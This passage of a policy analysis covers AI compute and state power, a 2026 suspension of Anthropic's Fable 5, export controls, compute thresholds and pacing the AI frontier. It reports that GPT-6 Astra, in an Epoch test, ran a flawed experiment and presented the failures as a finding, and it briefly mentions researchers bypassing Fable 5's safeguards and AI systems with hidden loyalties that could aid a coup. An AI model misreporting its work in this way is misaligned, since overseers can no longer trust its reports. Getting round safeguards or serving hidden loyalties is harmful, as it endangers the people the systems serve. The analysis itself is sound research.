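| Situation | s | r | Total output | Citizens' share | Citizens' income |
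|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before AI | 60% | 40% | 1 | 30% | 0.30 |
| AI does most of the work | 10% | 40% | 1 | 5% | 0.05 |
| The same, with ten times the output | 10% | 40% | 10 | 5% | 0.50 |
| AI replaces only soldiers and police | 60% | 10% | 1 | 10% | 0.10 |

The third row is a case of relative disempowerment. Citizens are richer than before, even though their share has fallen to a sixth of what it was. With a drop that large, output has to grow more than sixfold for citizens to be richer, and no finite growth would be enough if s fell to zero. Carvalho (2025), in *The Political-Economic Risks of AI*, likewise thinks AI could bring abundance and unprecedented freedom, and treats the collapse of democratic institutions as an unlikely but extreme outcome.

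The last row shows that cheap repression alone can deprive citizens of most of their share, even while the economy still depends on them completely. The arguments about soldiers and taxpayers therefore describe separate dangers, and protecting jobs would do little about the first.

The labour share is also a poor measure of leverage. If workers refuse to work, a ruler loses whatever the economy can't produce without them, which may be worth much more than their wages. In Epoch AI's GATE model, output falls to zero if nobody does the tasks that AI can't do, so s would be 100% until AI could do the last of them. Workers' leverage might then disappear suddenly instead of declining year by year. But workers have to act together to use this leverage, which gets harder when AI can replace some of them at once.

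The model leaves out laws and elections, which is a large gap. Pensioners in most democracies no longer produce anything for the market, yet governments pay them a substantial share of national income. They can vote, and many workers expect to need a pension themselves. A country where most people live on such payments would be a harder test of whether elections can protect the incomes of people who don't work.

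### The suspension of Fable 5

On 9 June 2026 Anthropic, one of the largest users of AI compute, released Fable 5 to the public, along with the more restricted Mythos 5. Three days later the US government gave the company an order in a letter from the Commerce Department.

Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) is a first-hand account from that day. The order barred every foreign national from both models, including those living in the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees. The company couldn't reliably check its users' nationality, so it turned the models off for everyone. Rozenshtein's *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (2026) reports that the shutdown took only hours. Anthropic's other models stayed available.

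The two sides disagreed about the reason. Researchers at Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with compute, had found a way around some of Fable 5's safeguards. David Sacks, the White House's former AI adviser, called the result a working cyber weapon. Anthropic said the technique had found a few minor flaws that other public models could also find. Anthropic's later tests of its own and competitors' models supported this, but the company was defending its own product.

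According to Sacks, officials had first asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and it had refused. This sequence closely fits Robert Dahl's measure of power, which is the difference an action makes to the probability that somebody complies. The request made almost no difference, while the order raised the probability of withdrawal from near zero to near one. The government didn't own the chips and didn't need to send anyone to the data centres.

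The company complied, but the legal basis for the letter was much less certain. The Commerce Department used a procedure that lets it tell a single company, without notice, that it needs a licence for an export. Officials had often used such letters for chips. According to The National Law Review's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026), this was the first known use of export controls against a particular frontier model.

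Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* explains that the main difficulty is that a person who uses a model over the internet exchanges text with it but never receives the model itself. The Commerce Department had previously treated similar cloud services as outside its export rules. The letter also cited a rule about military intelligence in certain countries, but applied to foreigners from every country. The company Legion Legaltech challenged the order in court on 23 June.

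Anthropic protested but complied. The government allowed some US organisations to use Mythos 5 again on 26 June and lifted the controls on 30 June. Access to Fable 5 returned the next day. In the meantime, Anthropic had trained a filter that blocked the reported technique more than 99% of the time. It also promised the government earlier access to new models, staff for joint research and a significant amount of compute for testing.

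This is strong evidence against the claim that owning or controlling a lot of compute now puts a company beyond a government's reach. Anthropic depends on courts, banks and electricity suppliers, and its staff can go to prison. The company also had some leverage, since Rozenshtein notes that a long ban could have damaged confidence in the whole US AI industry. But we can't tell from one case what would happen if a company could do without the state's services, or if a government tried to seize its chips instead of suspending a product for 19 days.

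The episode also partly supports the worry about heads of state. A few officials withdrew a product used by hundreds of millions of people, through a confidential letter and without a hearing. Even if they were right about the danger, officials could use the same power for political purposes. Rozenshtein therefore wants Congress to set standards and a defined procedure for blocking models. Days before the order, Anthropic's head, Dario Amodei, had called for a similar power and for protection against political favouritism.

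### Limits on those who control AI

Laws can restrain companies, as the suspension showed, but a law that restrains the government also depends on officials who will obey a court. Davidson and colleagues recommend that governments adopt principles for their own use of advanced AI, and that AI developers enforce rules against misuse and have their systems audited for secret loyalties. These rules could limit the abuse of power, as soldiers can now by refusing orders. For example, an army's AI could require approval from more than one authority before acting against people in its own country.

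Elections give citizens influence that doesn't depend on how much they produce. Jedlička's main point is that elections also let voters react before they lose their economic leverage. But people have to count the votes and make a defeated leader step down. If machines under that leader's control had replaced those people, winning an election would not be enough to remove the leader.

**Competing companies** give customers an alternative. When Fable 5 became unavailable, customers could move to another Anthropic model or to a rival's, though The National Law Review warned businesses to check for internal tools that called Fable 5 automatically. Davidson and colleagues recommend that governments buy AI for critical systems from several independent suppliers. How well this works depends on how governments combine the systems. If each of three suppliers has a 5% chance of hiding a secret loyalty,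 and a coup requires all three systems, the risk is about 1 in 8,000. If any one system is enough, the risk is about 14%, compared with 5% for a single supplier. Competition also does not restrain a government that can give orders to all the companies.

**Public ownership** would give citizens an income from AI that doesn't depend on their jobs. Alaska has paid residents an annual dividend from its oil fund since 1982, and a similar fund could hold shares in AI companies or data centres. However, the bargaining model suggests that a ruler prepared to use force could limit how much citizens keep. If the ruler would lose only 10% of output through repression, citizens who own 40% of the economy on paper could keep no more than 10%. Government ownership of the chips themselves could make this worse by giving the ruler more AI to use for repression.

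**Public access** leaves the chips with their owners but spreads the benefits. Vipra and Korinek suggest regulating the leading developers somewhat like electricity companies, with reasonable prices and equal access for customers. Davidson and colleagues want developers to share their most capable systems with multiple stakeholders, which could include courts, legislatures and independent researchers. A parliament with its own access to strong AI could inspect military software for hidden loyalties or detect preparations for a coup. This would make repression harder even if citizens did very little of the country's work.

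## How far the evidence supports the step from compute to power

Claims about compute and power differ in what supports them, and policy arguments often slide from well-supported claims to unsupported ones. The US lead over China gives an example of each kind:

- **Measured.** Chinese models trailed American ones by an average of seven months on the ECI through the end of 2025. Anyone with the benchmark scores and release dates can check this.
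- **Conditional on a model.** The 13-month lead calculated from a 16-fold compute advantage depends on the assumptions of the lead formula. The measured gap is about half as long, so at least one of them fails.
- **Not addressed by any model.** Would a seven-month lead, or a 13-month one, let the United States win concessions from China in a trade dispute? The contest success function seems to offer an answer, but nobody can estimate its exponent for AI.

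### How errors build up

An analyst who wants to know how much AI labour adds to a country's output might multiply four estimates: the number of chips, the agents each chip can run, the acceptable work each agent does, and what that work adds to output. Let each be uncertain by a factor of 2, meaning that one standard deviation on a logarithmic scale is a doubling or a halving. Multiplying numbers means adding their logarithms, and the variances of independent errors add up too. The standard deviation of the product is therefore

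√(4 × (ln 2)²) = 2 × ln 2 = ln 4

The product is uncertain by a factor of 4, taken as one standard deviation. The factor would be 16 if all four errors always pointed the same way, but independent errors partly cancel. A 90% interval extends 1.645 standard deviations each way, which is a factor of 4 to the power 1.645, or about 9.8. If the central estimate were $100 billion, the interval would run from about $10 billion to $1 trillion.

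Errors often have a common cause. For example, if developers train their models for particular tests, an analyst who relies on those tests will overestimate both how much acceptable work an agent does and how much that work is worth. If every pair of errors has a correlation of r, the variance is 1 + 3r times what it would be if the errors were independent.

| Correlation between errors (r) | Uncertainty of the product | 90% interval, either way |
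|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4× | 10× |
| 0.2 | 6× | 18× |
| 0.5 | 9× | 37× |
| 1 | 16× | 96× |

Errors with a common cause can also cancel out. In Cunningham and colleagues' test of the research feedback loop, a lower value for the effect of compute came with a higher value for algorithmic progress, and the result hardly changed.

Better chip counts would do little to reduce the total uncertainty. The 90% intervals for chip sales extend to about 1.5 times the central estimate, so one standard deviation is only a factor of 1.28. If each of the other three links is still uncertain by a factor of 2, perfect chip counts would reduce the uncertainty in the product of all four links from a factor of 3.4 to a factor of 3.3.

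Comparisons between countries are safer than totals, because an error that affects both countries equally cancels out. The United States has about seven times as many potential AI workers as China whether one H100 does the work of two people or 150. But the error no longer cancels out once human workers are included. At 4.5 workers per H100, China has more than three times as many human and AI workers combined as the United States, while at 150 the United States has almost twice as many as China.

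None of this covers the possibility that a formula is wrong or leaves out something important, so the intervals are best read as minimums.

### Why correlation isn't enough

The countries with the most AI compute also tend to have money, skilled people and governments that support their industries. All of these help a country acquire compute, and they would make a country powerful even if AI didn't exist.

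An invented example shows how much ignoring wealth could overstate the effect of compute. Suppose a country's power is proportional to compute^0.2 × wealth^0.6, and compute rises in proportion to wealth. A country with ten times as much of both has 10^0.8, or 6.3, times the power. Someone who saw only compute and power would fit an exponent of 0.8 and predict that a country that lost half its compute would lose 43% of its power, but it would lose only 13% if its wealth stayed the same.

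Only two countries have a large share of the world's AI compute, which is too few for a useful comparison of equally rich countries. Comparing countries with equal talent would hide part of compute's effect, because compute attracts talent. Qian, who studies AI in China at the research organisation GovAI, reports that Chinese laboratories struggle to recruit researchers working in the United States partly because a shortage of chips leaves less freedom to try new ideas. Causation also runs from power to compute, since the US government can restrict China's access to chips only because it already has influence over the companies and countries that make them.

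The most useful evidence would come from a sudden cut in the supply of compute that had nothing to do with the affected companies' money, talent or prospects. Researchers could then compare those companies with similar ones that kept their compute, before and after the cut. Export controls are an imperfect version of this, because governments aim them at the rivals that worry them most and companies that see them coming can stockpile. A fire or a long power failure at a data centre would be a cleaner test, but probably too small for us to learn anything about states.

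### The tightening of chip rental in Asia

In late 2026, the US Commerce Department tightened its rules on how data centres rent chips to Chinese companies. Tom's Hardware relays a Reuters report that Zhipu AI delayed its releases because it had less access to advanced chips, and a Bloomberg report that Asian data centres now have spare capacity. The spare capacity suggests that the rules did take compute away from Chinese tenants. We would expect a delay like Zhipu's if compute matters, but Zhipu is only one company and the explanation is second-hand.

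A wider gap between Chinese and American models would be harder to interpret, because both the new protections against distillation and the release of much better American models could contribute to it. The best public American model now scores 65 on Artificial Analysis's Intelligence Index, and the best Chinese one scores 47. Artificial Analysis has changed how it calculates the index, so comparing this gap with an older one would mix real changes with the effects of the new scoring.

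A comparison within China would avoid some of these problems. DeepSeek is moving to Huawei's chips, so the rental rules should hurt it less than Zhipu. Both companies face the same protections against distillation. If Zhipu fell behind DeepSeek over the next year, that would be fairly good evidence that rented compute matters. It wouldn't be conclusive, because DeepSeek also has to rewrite software for the new chips, which could slow it down.

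The effect may also be too small to detect. Under the lead formula, halving a developer's compute eventually delays it by about three months, and the wide variation between individual Chinese models could easily mask a delay of that size.

Even a clear result would apply only to AI models. To draw conclusions about power, researchers would have to find decisions by China's government, or by its customers abroad, that would have been different with more chips.

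### Who uses AI

Owning compute is not always the same as benefiting from it. *An Evaluation Framework for National AI Regulation* (Prabhakar, R S and colleagues, 2026) points out that a supercomputer's ranking doesn't establish that outside researchers can use it, and that public sources rarely show how fully companies use their clusters.

Some of the best public data on AI use comes from OpenRouter, a platform where developers send requests to models from many companies. It served more than 5 million developers by the end of 2025, according to *State of AI* (Aubakirova and Midha, 2025). *Chinese AI firms challenge U.S. rivals on price* (Dong-Ilbo, 2026) reports that Chinese models received about 48% of requests in the second week of October 2026, compared with 40.3% for OpenAI, Google and Anthropic combined.

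Counting tokens favours China even more. Yicai Global's *Chinese LLMs Rank First in Call Volume on OpenRouter* (2026) reports that in the week ending 22 November, the six Chinese models in OpenRouter's top nine processed 111 trillion tokens and the three American ones 19 trillion. A week later the ratio of Chinese to American tokens had risen from about 6 to almost 12, according to the Hong Kong news item *【ＡＩ】中國AI大模型周調用量環比增近50%，DeepSeek單款模型達100萬億Token創新高* (etnet, 2026). Ratios based on nine models are bound to be erratic. One cheap DeepSeek model processed 100 trillion tokens in the second week, 40% of OpenRouter's total.

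Measuring by spending gives a very different result. Codesota's *OpenRouter trends* (2026) estimated each developer's share of tokens and of the money spent on them in the four weeks to mid-April. The second and third rows of this table are its figures added up by country. The last row comes from a Stanford analysis of Hugging Face, the main site for sharing open models, which The Decoder reported in *China captured the global lead in open-weight AI development during 2025*.

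| Measure | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| AI compute received, 2022 to 2026 | 72% | 10% |
| Tokens on OpenRouter, April 2026 | 37% | 52% |
| Spending on OpenRouter, April 2026 | 78% | 22% |
| Model downloads from Hugging Face, year to August 2025 | 15.8% | 17.1% |

American models earned about five times as much per token as Chinese models. DeepSeek charges as little as 15 cents per million input tokens, while OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol costs $2 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 costs $4. China's six leading AI companies together earn about a tenth as much as OpenAI and Anthropic, according to 80,000 Hours.

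OpenRouter isn't representative of the whole market. Yicai Global explains that it misses requests sent directly to AI developers, most use through cloud companies, and consumer apps such as ChatGPT. It probably overstates China's share, because it appeals to programmers who want to switch between cheap models.

These figures are consistent with the compute figures, because a model's origin doesn't determine whose chips it runs on. If a cloud company in Texas runs DeepSeek's open model for a customer in Brazil, the tokens count as Chinese in OpenRouter's data, although the chips and much of the revenue are American. Chinese models can therefore produce half the tokens on such a platform even if China has only a tenth of the world's compute, or less.

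Developers also build on Chinese models, which were the base for 63% of new fine-tuned models on Hugging Face in September 2025. Trivium China Podcast's *China Isn't Ignoring AI risk. It's rejecting America's Version of It* put the share at roughly 70% in autumn 2026. Stanford HAI's *Beyond DeepSeek* notes that adoption is growing in the United States too. According to Homeland Security News Wire's *Open Models Are Becoming a Tool of Chinese Statecraft*, Japan's government helped fund Rakuten AI 3.0, which is built on DeepSeek V3, and Singapore's flagship model is built on Alibaba's Qwen.

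The same article describes this as a source of leverage for Beijing. That leverage seems weak for now, because China can't take back a model that others have downloaded. It could withhold future versions, but users could keep the old one or switch to a competitor's. A hidden flaw or political slant in a widely used model would be a bigger danger, and counting downloads can't reveal either.

### Adoption rates

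Microsoft estimates the share of people aged 15 to 64 who use generative AI. For the second quarter of 2026, Goron's *Ireland rises to third globally for AI adoption* gives 73.3% for the United Arab Emirates, 64.3% for Singapore, 49.9% for Ireland and 18.8% for the world. A Chinese report on the same data, 凤凰网's *微软报告：全球劳动年龄人口AI采用率2026Q2达18.8%，环比增长1%* (2026), ranks the United States 21st, with 33.0%. The United States has by far the most compute, but its adoption rate is well below those of several countries that have very little.

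According to Il Sole 24 Ore's *A livello globale, il 17,8% degli adulti in età lavorativa utilizza l'intelligenza* (2026), one explanation Microsoft offers is that new tools take longer to reach a very large workforce. The adoption rate also doesn't show how many people use AI, and the United States has roughly ten times as many users as the Emirates.

Jornal do Commercio's *Revolução da IA acelera em ritmo desigual* (2026) explains that the adoption estimates come from data Microsoft collects from its own products, adjusted for market share, internet access and population. The adjustment is probably least reliable in countries such as China, where people mostly use local AI services. A user count also gives the same weight to someone who asks for a recipe as to an engineer who runs agents all day, so adoption rates are only loosely related to what AI adds to an economy.

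### Invention and diffusion

The political scientist Jeffrey Ding argues that how widely a country uses a technology matters more than whether it invented it. In *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024), he studies general-purpose technologies, such as electricity, that can change work in almost every industry. These raise a country's productivity only when ordinary companies adopt them, which usually takes decades. Ding thinks the countries that do this best are those that train large numbers of competent engineers, rather than a few brilliant ones. He compares three periods:

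| Period | Leader in invention or new industries | Ding's explanation of the outcome |
|---|---|---|
| First industrial revolution | No clear monopoly; France also had excellent scientists | Britain pulled ahead because its many skilled mechanics spread machinery through one trade after another |
| Second industrial revolution | Germany, especially in chemicals | The United States overtook Britain by spreading machine tools and standardised parts |
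| Late twentieth century | Japan, in consumer electronics and memory chips | Japan didn't overtake the United States, which spread computers more widely through its economy |

If AI follows this pattern, having the best model a few months before others would matter much less than how many hospitals, factories and public offices use AI well. Compute would still matter, but more for running models than for training them, and a country could rent some of what it needed.

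The third case is weaker than the others. The United States both invented and spread much of modern computing, so either explanation could account for its success. The causal problem also applies here, because a country with many good engineers would probably have become more productive for other reasons too. Three cases are also too few to establish a general law.

AI could also break the pattern. Past technologies spread slowly partly because companies had to train people and reorganise work around new machines. If AI systems could do much of that themselves, diffusion might take years instead of decades and depend less on a country's supply of engineers. If AI research accelerated sharply, the leader might gain a large advantage before diffusion mattered. Today's adoption figures can't test either possibility, but they show that inventing AI and using it widely are already different things.

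### Resources and useful work

In December 2026, Qian argued that Americans who expect China to overtake them often mistake resources for useful capabilities. China's large pool of scientists is one example. Of 100 researchers of Chinese origin who worked at US institutions in 2019, 87 still did in 2025, and DeepSeek had a twentieth of Anthropic's staff at the end of that year.

Data is another factor. China's huge population under surveillance may not give it better training data, as observers often assume. Chinese accounts for only about 1.1% of web content, and platforms such as WeChat block crawlers and have little reason to share data with competitors. The leading models also depend increasingly on specialised data for reinforcement learning, and China's industry for producing such data is young.

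Qian makes the same point about electricity, noting that industry uses almost two-thirds of China's supply and that the country is still short of chips. Qian adds that China generates less electricity per person than the United States, but a national average doesn't determine whether a particular data centre can get power. The argument is strongest for the next year or two, the period that matters for deciding whether the United States can safely slow down. Over a decade, China could shift more of its electricity and engineers to AI.

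Compute is also a resource, so people can make the same mistake about America's chips. Chips are much closer to the finished product than electricity is, but somebody still has to use them to build good models, and then use the models to do useful work.

Epoch AI has tested the last of these steps on its own office work, such as designing graphics and planning research projects. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that in the October 2026 round, the best models met 65% of the criteria that Epoch applies to its employees. A person who submitted any of that work would have had to revise it. In one task, GPT-6 Astra ran an experiment with a token limit so low that 22% of runs produced no answer, then reported the failures as a finding about the models it was testing. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that even the two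 models that lead the ECI fell short in the November round.

This is a small test at one organisation, whose staff chose the tasks. A draft that fails the standard can still save time if fixing it is quicker than starting from nothing. But the results show why an analyst can't convert a high ECI score directly into a number of workers.

The benefit may also come in jumps. Hong and colleagues removed a basic chart-making task from the test because Claude Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart at the first attempt, and Epoch AI now partly automates that step. If AI became this reliable at many tasks at about the same time, the amount of useful AI labour could rise much faster than compute or benchmark scores.

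## How governments and forecasters use the models

Governments have been writing quantities from these models into law since 2022, although nobody has established how much compute adds to a state's power. Some laws apply to any AI model trained with more than a certain amount of compute, and export controls limit the speed of the chips that Chinese companies can buy. Officials and AI developers also use estimates of the US lead to argue about whether American companies can slow down without losing it.

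### Compute thresholds

A compute threshold is an amount of training compute above which a legal duty applies. The European Union's AI Act sets one at 10²⁵ FLOP. A general-purpose model above that level counts as a systemic risk unless its developer can show otherwise. The developer must notify the European Commission, test the model, reduce the risks it finds and report serious incidents. These duties have applied since August 2025, and the Commission gained the power to enforce them a year later.

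In the United States, President Biden's executive order of October 2023 required developers to report training runs above 10²⁶ FLOP. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, but some states have adopted the same threshold. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, uses it and places the heaviest duties on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. New York's RAISE Act also uses the threshold and takes effect in January 2027.

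Training a model with 10²⁵ FLOP costs about $14 million at $2 an hour for an H100, and 10²⁶ FLOP costs about $140 million, so legal thresholds at these levels exempt most universities and small companies. Developers also know before training whether a model will cross a threshold, which they couldn't know if the law depended on test results.

The number of models above a fixed compute threshold grows quickly. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) identified xAI's Grok-3, released in February 2025, as the first model above 10²⁶ FLOP. Its median projection is 10 such models by 2026, about 30 by the start of 2027, 80 by 2028 and over 200 by 2030. The projection covers only notable models and counts all versions trained from the same base model as one. The number of companies also matters to regulators, since ten companies with 20 models each would be easier to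 supervise than 200 companies with one each.

### The case against a fixed number

Hooker (2024), in *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy*, points out that neither the EU nor the US government justified the compute threshold it chose. She argues that compute is a poor guide to risk because better data and training methods let small models outperform much larger ones. Llama-3 8B, for example, easily beats Falcon 180B, which has over 20 times as many parameters. But Llama-3 8B trained on about 15 trillion tokens and Falcon on 3.5 trillion, so by the formula C = 6ND, Falcon used only about five times as much training compute. The example still supports her argument, but less strongly than the parameter counts suggest.

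Hooker also objects that training compute leaves out the compute a model uses when it answers, and that the laws don't specify which operations to count. For example, a developer might train a model on the outputs of a bigger one and report only the compute for the smaller. When she wrote in July 2024, no model in use had reached 10²⁶ FLOP, but far smaller models already caused harms such as toxic text and leaks of private data.

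Estimates for newer models illustrate her point about capability. Epoch AI speculatively estimates that GPT-5 was trained with 6.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which is below the American threshold, although GPT-5 was more capable than any earlier model. Kimi K2 Thinking, estimated at 4.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP, was below the lower European threshold, but its capabilities were only seven months behind those of the best American models.

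Such cases will become more common as methods improve. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* estimates that the compute needed to match an existing model will fall about 20-fold over a year, with a very wide margin of error. At that rate, a developer could match a 10²⁶ FLOP model with less than 10²⁵ FLOP after just over nine months. If the requirement fell threefold a year, the same reduction would take about two years.

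Hooker recommends a threshold that adjusts automatically to cover a fixed percentage of each year's models, along with an index that combines several measures of risk. In a year with 162 notable models, a rule covering the top 5% would apply to eight. This would keep the regulator's workload manageable. But developers couldn't be sure in advance whether a model would be covered, and the rule would select eight models regardless of how many were dangerous.

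Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler defended compute thresholds in 2024 as a first filter. Models above the threshold are tested further, and the test results determine what their developers have to do. This answers the complaint that thresholds catch harmless models, because those models would pass the tests. Dangerous models below the threshold would still go untested. The EU partly addresses this gap by allowing the Commission to designate a model below 10²⁵ FLOP as a systemic risk on other grounds.

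### What export controls limit

The main US export controls on AI chips, in place since October 2022, apply to individual chips rather than to a country's total compute. Since 2023 they have measured a chip by its total processing performance:

total processing performance = peak speed in trillions of operations per second × bits per number

An H100 performs 1,979 trillion operations per second on 8-bit numbers, which, multiplied by 8, gives a score of about 15,800. The score is the same at 16 bits because the chip runs at half the speed. A chip with a score of 4,800 or more needs a licence for China. Nvidia designed the H20, which has a score of about 2,400, for the Chinese market. A second limit, on performance per unit of chip area, stops companies from getting around the first by selling larger numbers of smaller chips.

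The score does not measure memory, and the H20's memory is faster than the H100's, so the H20 is better at running models than its score implies. This matters more now that models use more compute to answer, a shift Chris Miller and Lennart Heim discussed in ChinaTalk's *AI Geopolitics in the Age of Test-Time Compute*.

In January 2025 the outgoing Biden administration published the AI diffusion rule, which would have limited national totals of AI chips as well. The United States and 18 allies could buy freely, while countries such as China and Russia remained barred. Most others were capped at 790 million units of total processing performance through 2027, or about 50,000 H100s, although companies could apply for permission to exceed the cap. Portugal was in this last group, and the data centre at Sines, with 470,000 H100-equivalents planned by September 2027, would have been more than nine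 times the cap.

The Trump administration withdrew the rule in May 2025, two days before companies had to comply. The Commerce Department said it would have stifled American innovation and demoted dozens of friendly countries to second-class status.

US policy on chip exports to China has changed several times since. The government restricted the H20 in April 2025 and allowed it again that summer. In January 2026 it began to consider licences case by case for chips with scores below 21,000, including the H200, which is over six times as fast as the H20. Late in the year, it tightened the rules on renting chips to Chinese companies. By the end of 2026, the government was more willing to allow sales of some advanced chips to China than it had been two years earlier, but stricter about rentals.

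### The effect on a rival's compute

Analysts estimate what controls do to China's supply by adding up its sources:

new compute = domestic production + legal imports + smuggled chips + rented capacity

Anthropic cites an analysis that puts Huawei's total capacity at 4% of Nvidia's in 2026 and 2% in 2027, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic frames AI competition with China as a now-or-never moment for Washington*. The invented example below sets Nvidia's output at 100 and Huawei's at 4. The last row uses the lead formula, with effective compute growing 13-fold a year. It assumes that the difference in supply lasts long enough to change China's total compute by the same factor.

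| | Strict enforcement | Smuggling and rental | Legal sales as well |
|---|---|---|---|
| Huawei's output | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Smuggled or rented | 0 | 4 | 4 |
| Bought legally from Nvidia | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| Total | 4 | 8 | 18 |
| Reduction in the US lead | none | 3 months | 7 months |

China makes so few chips that even a modest share of Nvidia's output would greatly increase its supply. Supporters of export controls therefore pay close attention to exceptions and enforcement.

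Anthropic argues that a commanding US lead in 2028 depends on tightening these controls and stopping distillation. Anthropic's Tarun Chhabra told senators that if they remembered one thing, it should be the importance of access to advanced chips. Chhabra (2025) also criticised the Biden administration for acting too slowly. IFP wants stronger controls on chips and chipmaking machines to give the government more time and leverage to deal with automated AI research.

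Critics disagree about whether the controls achieve their aim and whether that aim justifies their drawbacks. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, has said that they mainly encouraged Chinese companies to develop their own chips. He has an interest in selling to China, and Huawei's small output suggests that Chinese chipmakers are far from replacing Nvidia, although a 2027 forecast is not good evidence about the 2030s.

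Jeffrey Ding questions the military benefit of a short lead in AI. In ChinAI's *Anthropic’s Dogma on US-China AI Competition*, he reports that electricity changed armed forces over decades, mostly through communication, transport and logistics rather than spectacular weapons. If AI follows the same path, a lead of a few months would be worth much less than Anthropic claims. Ding accepts that AI could be different if it speeds up its own development, but he doubts that organisations could avoid adapting. He cites the changes OpenAI's engineers had to make when they built a product entirely with AI-written code.

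### How far the leader can slow down

Pacing means deliberately slowing development of the most capable AI systems. 80,000 Hours reports that David Sacks, the former White House adviser, reasoned that the United States was only six to nine months ahead of China and that "every month counts". Dario Amodei wants to slow down, but in the passage Qian quotes, he accepts that the size of the lead limits any slowdown.

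If effective compute grows 13-fold a year, halving the leader's compute once sets it back by only ln 2 / ln 13 years, or 3.2 months. At fivefold growth, the delay is 5.2 months.

A limit on growth is different, because its cost keeps rising. Suppose the follower's effective compute grows by a factor of g a year, but the leader's by only h. The follower catches up after

lead × ln g / (ln g − ln h)

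The table shows what happens if the leader stops increasing its training compute and improves only through better algorithms, while the follower's effective compute still grows 13-fold a year.

| Lead at the start | Catches up if algorithms improve 3× a year | Catches up if they improve 6× a year |
|---|---|---|
| 7 months | 12 months | 23 months |
| 9 months | 16 months | 30 months |
| 13 months | 23 months | 43 months |

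These times would be shorter if the leader's algorithmic progress slowed for lack of compute.

Amodei (2026) wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that an extra year or two before AI reaches critical capabilities could greatly reduce the danger. By his own rule, a lead of seven to nine months is too short to allow that delay. He therefore proposes keeping the lead as large as possible and coordinating with authoritarian governments where possible. If both sides slowed down equally, the gap in their capabilities would stay the same, so the size of the lead would no longer limit the delay. The campaign group Pause AI mainly asks for an international pause under a treaty.

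Qian objects that nobody has said how large a lead would be enough. When she asked people in Washington who favoured a bigger lead, none had a clear answer. Without a target, the chance to extend the lead by another month could become a reason to keep racing.

### Two ways to slow down

A December 2026 ChinaTalk analysis challenges the assumption that Chinese developers would keep the same pace if American companies slowed down. It compares them to a cyclist who saves energy by riding behind the leader, and who would lose some of that help if the leader slowed. The analysis estimates that following closely makes up at least half of the 13-month lead that the US compute advantage would otherwise give.

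ChinaTalk's first scenario restricts either American companies' compute or how far AI can automate their research. ChinaTalk expects this to eliminate much of the US lead, but probably not all of it. If followers always recover half of the lead that compute alone would give, halving US compute shortens that compute-only lead from 13 months to 9.8, and the actual lead from 6.5 months to 4.9. The US then loses 1.6 months of its lead, instead of the 3.2 it would lose if followers recovered none.

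In the second scenario, companies keep developing models at full speed but delay their release for more safety testing. ChinaTalk doesn't count this as pacing, because capabilities still grow as fast as before. It expects the true gap to hold steady or widen.

For example, suppose that Chinese models trail the newest public American model by seven months, unless China's own compute lets them do better, and that this compute alone would keep them within 13 months of the best private American model. If American companies release models two months after finishing them, Chinese models are nine months behind the best private one. If the companies wait eight months, that gap grows to 13 months, but the gap between public models shrinks from seven months to five, so anyone tracking only public benchmarks would conclude that China was catching up.

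The effect of delaying model releases depends on how much Chinese developers gain from released models. If most of the benefit comes from stolen secrets or ideas that spread between researchers, delays would do little. New protections may also reduce the gains. OpenAI says its testers' success at extracting hidden reasoning has fallen from 54% to under 1%. But a model's actions in coding tasks often remain visible, and ChinaTalk argues that coding is where Chinese companies have gained most from American models. Coding is also central to automated AI research, so a company that held a model back could still use it to build the next one.

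### Turning pacing into rules

*How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) proposes several rules that the US government could apply to US AI companies. The simplest is a temporary pause, which the government could enforce by making companies use all their compute to serve customers. A longer-term version would reserve, for example, 70% of compute for customers and 25% for safety research, and companies would publish nearly all the code and results from that research.

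If both percentages refer to a company's total compute, 5% is left for developing better models. For a company that previously used 60%, this is a 12-fold cut, which delays progress by almost 12 months. If the 25% applies only to what remains after serving customers, 22.5% is left and the delay is under five months. Lifland and colleagues expect domestic pacing to slow China too, because it would have weaker models to distil and less advanced methods to steal.

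They suggest adjusting the percentages based on measured capability, for example on the ECI. This would require better measurements than outsiders have now. The range for Kimi K2 Thinking spanned more than four ECI points, or over three months of progress at the recent rate.

Another option is to let companies use a model for AI research only if it finished training at least nine months earlier. If the best models improve by 15 ECI points a year, the companies' research would rely on models about 11 points below the best available. Lifland and colleagues would ideally regulate risk directly, for instance by requiring companies to keep existential risk below 1% a month. A company that stayed at that limit for a year would have an 11% chance of causing a catastrophe. No assessor can yet measure such risks reliably.

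In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published on 30 November, Amodei (2026) rejects a full pause but calls for a law that includes speed limits on AI building its own successors. According to Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*, a company would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to develop the next one, except for safety work. Amodei prefers limits on capability to caps on compute. Models above certain capability levels would be blocked unless safety had improved to match, but he doesn't propose specific levels.

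Anthropic has also postponed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks. Six weeks is about a fifth of a seven-month lead, but the delay won't shorten the US lead as long as other American companies keep going. Anthropic mainly risks falling behind OpenAI and Google.

Ordinary safety rules would reduce America's lead over China far less than any of these proposals would. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* estimates that the main demands of safety advocates would affect the race by 1% to 2%. If that meant 2% less compute, the lead would shrink by about three days at 13-fold annual growth, or five days at fivefold growth.

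### Where companies build data centres

Export controls affect where companies can send chips, but governments also compete to attract data centres. *The Compute Coalition* (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment paper, models how profitable a data centre would be in different countries. The model includes construction and computing equipment costs, operating expenses, revenue, taxes, and the time before a site starts operating.

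They find that delay matters most. A one-year delay costs a 100-megawatt American site more than $500 million over its life, or over 5% of its total value. Moderate tariffs on servers would cost about a third as much, and losing typical state tax breaks about 60% as much. Even doubling electricity prices would cost less than a year's delay.

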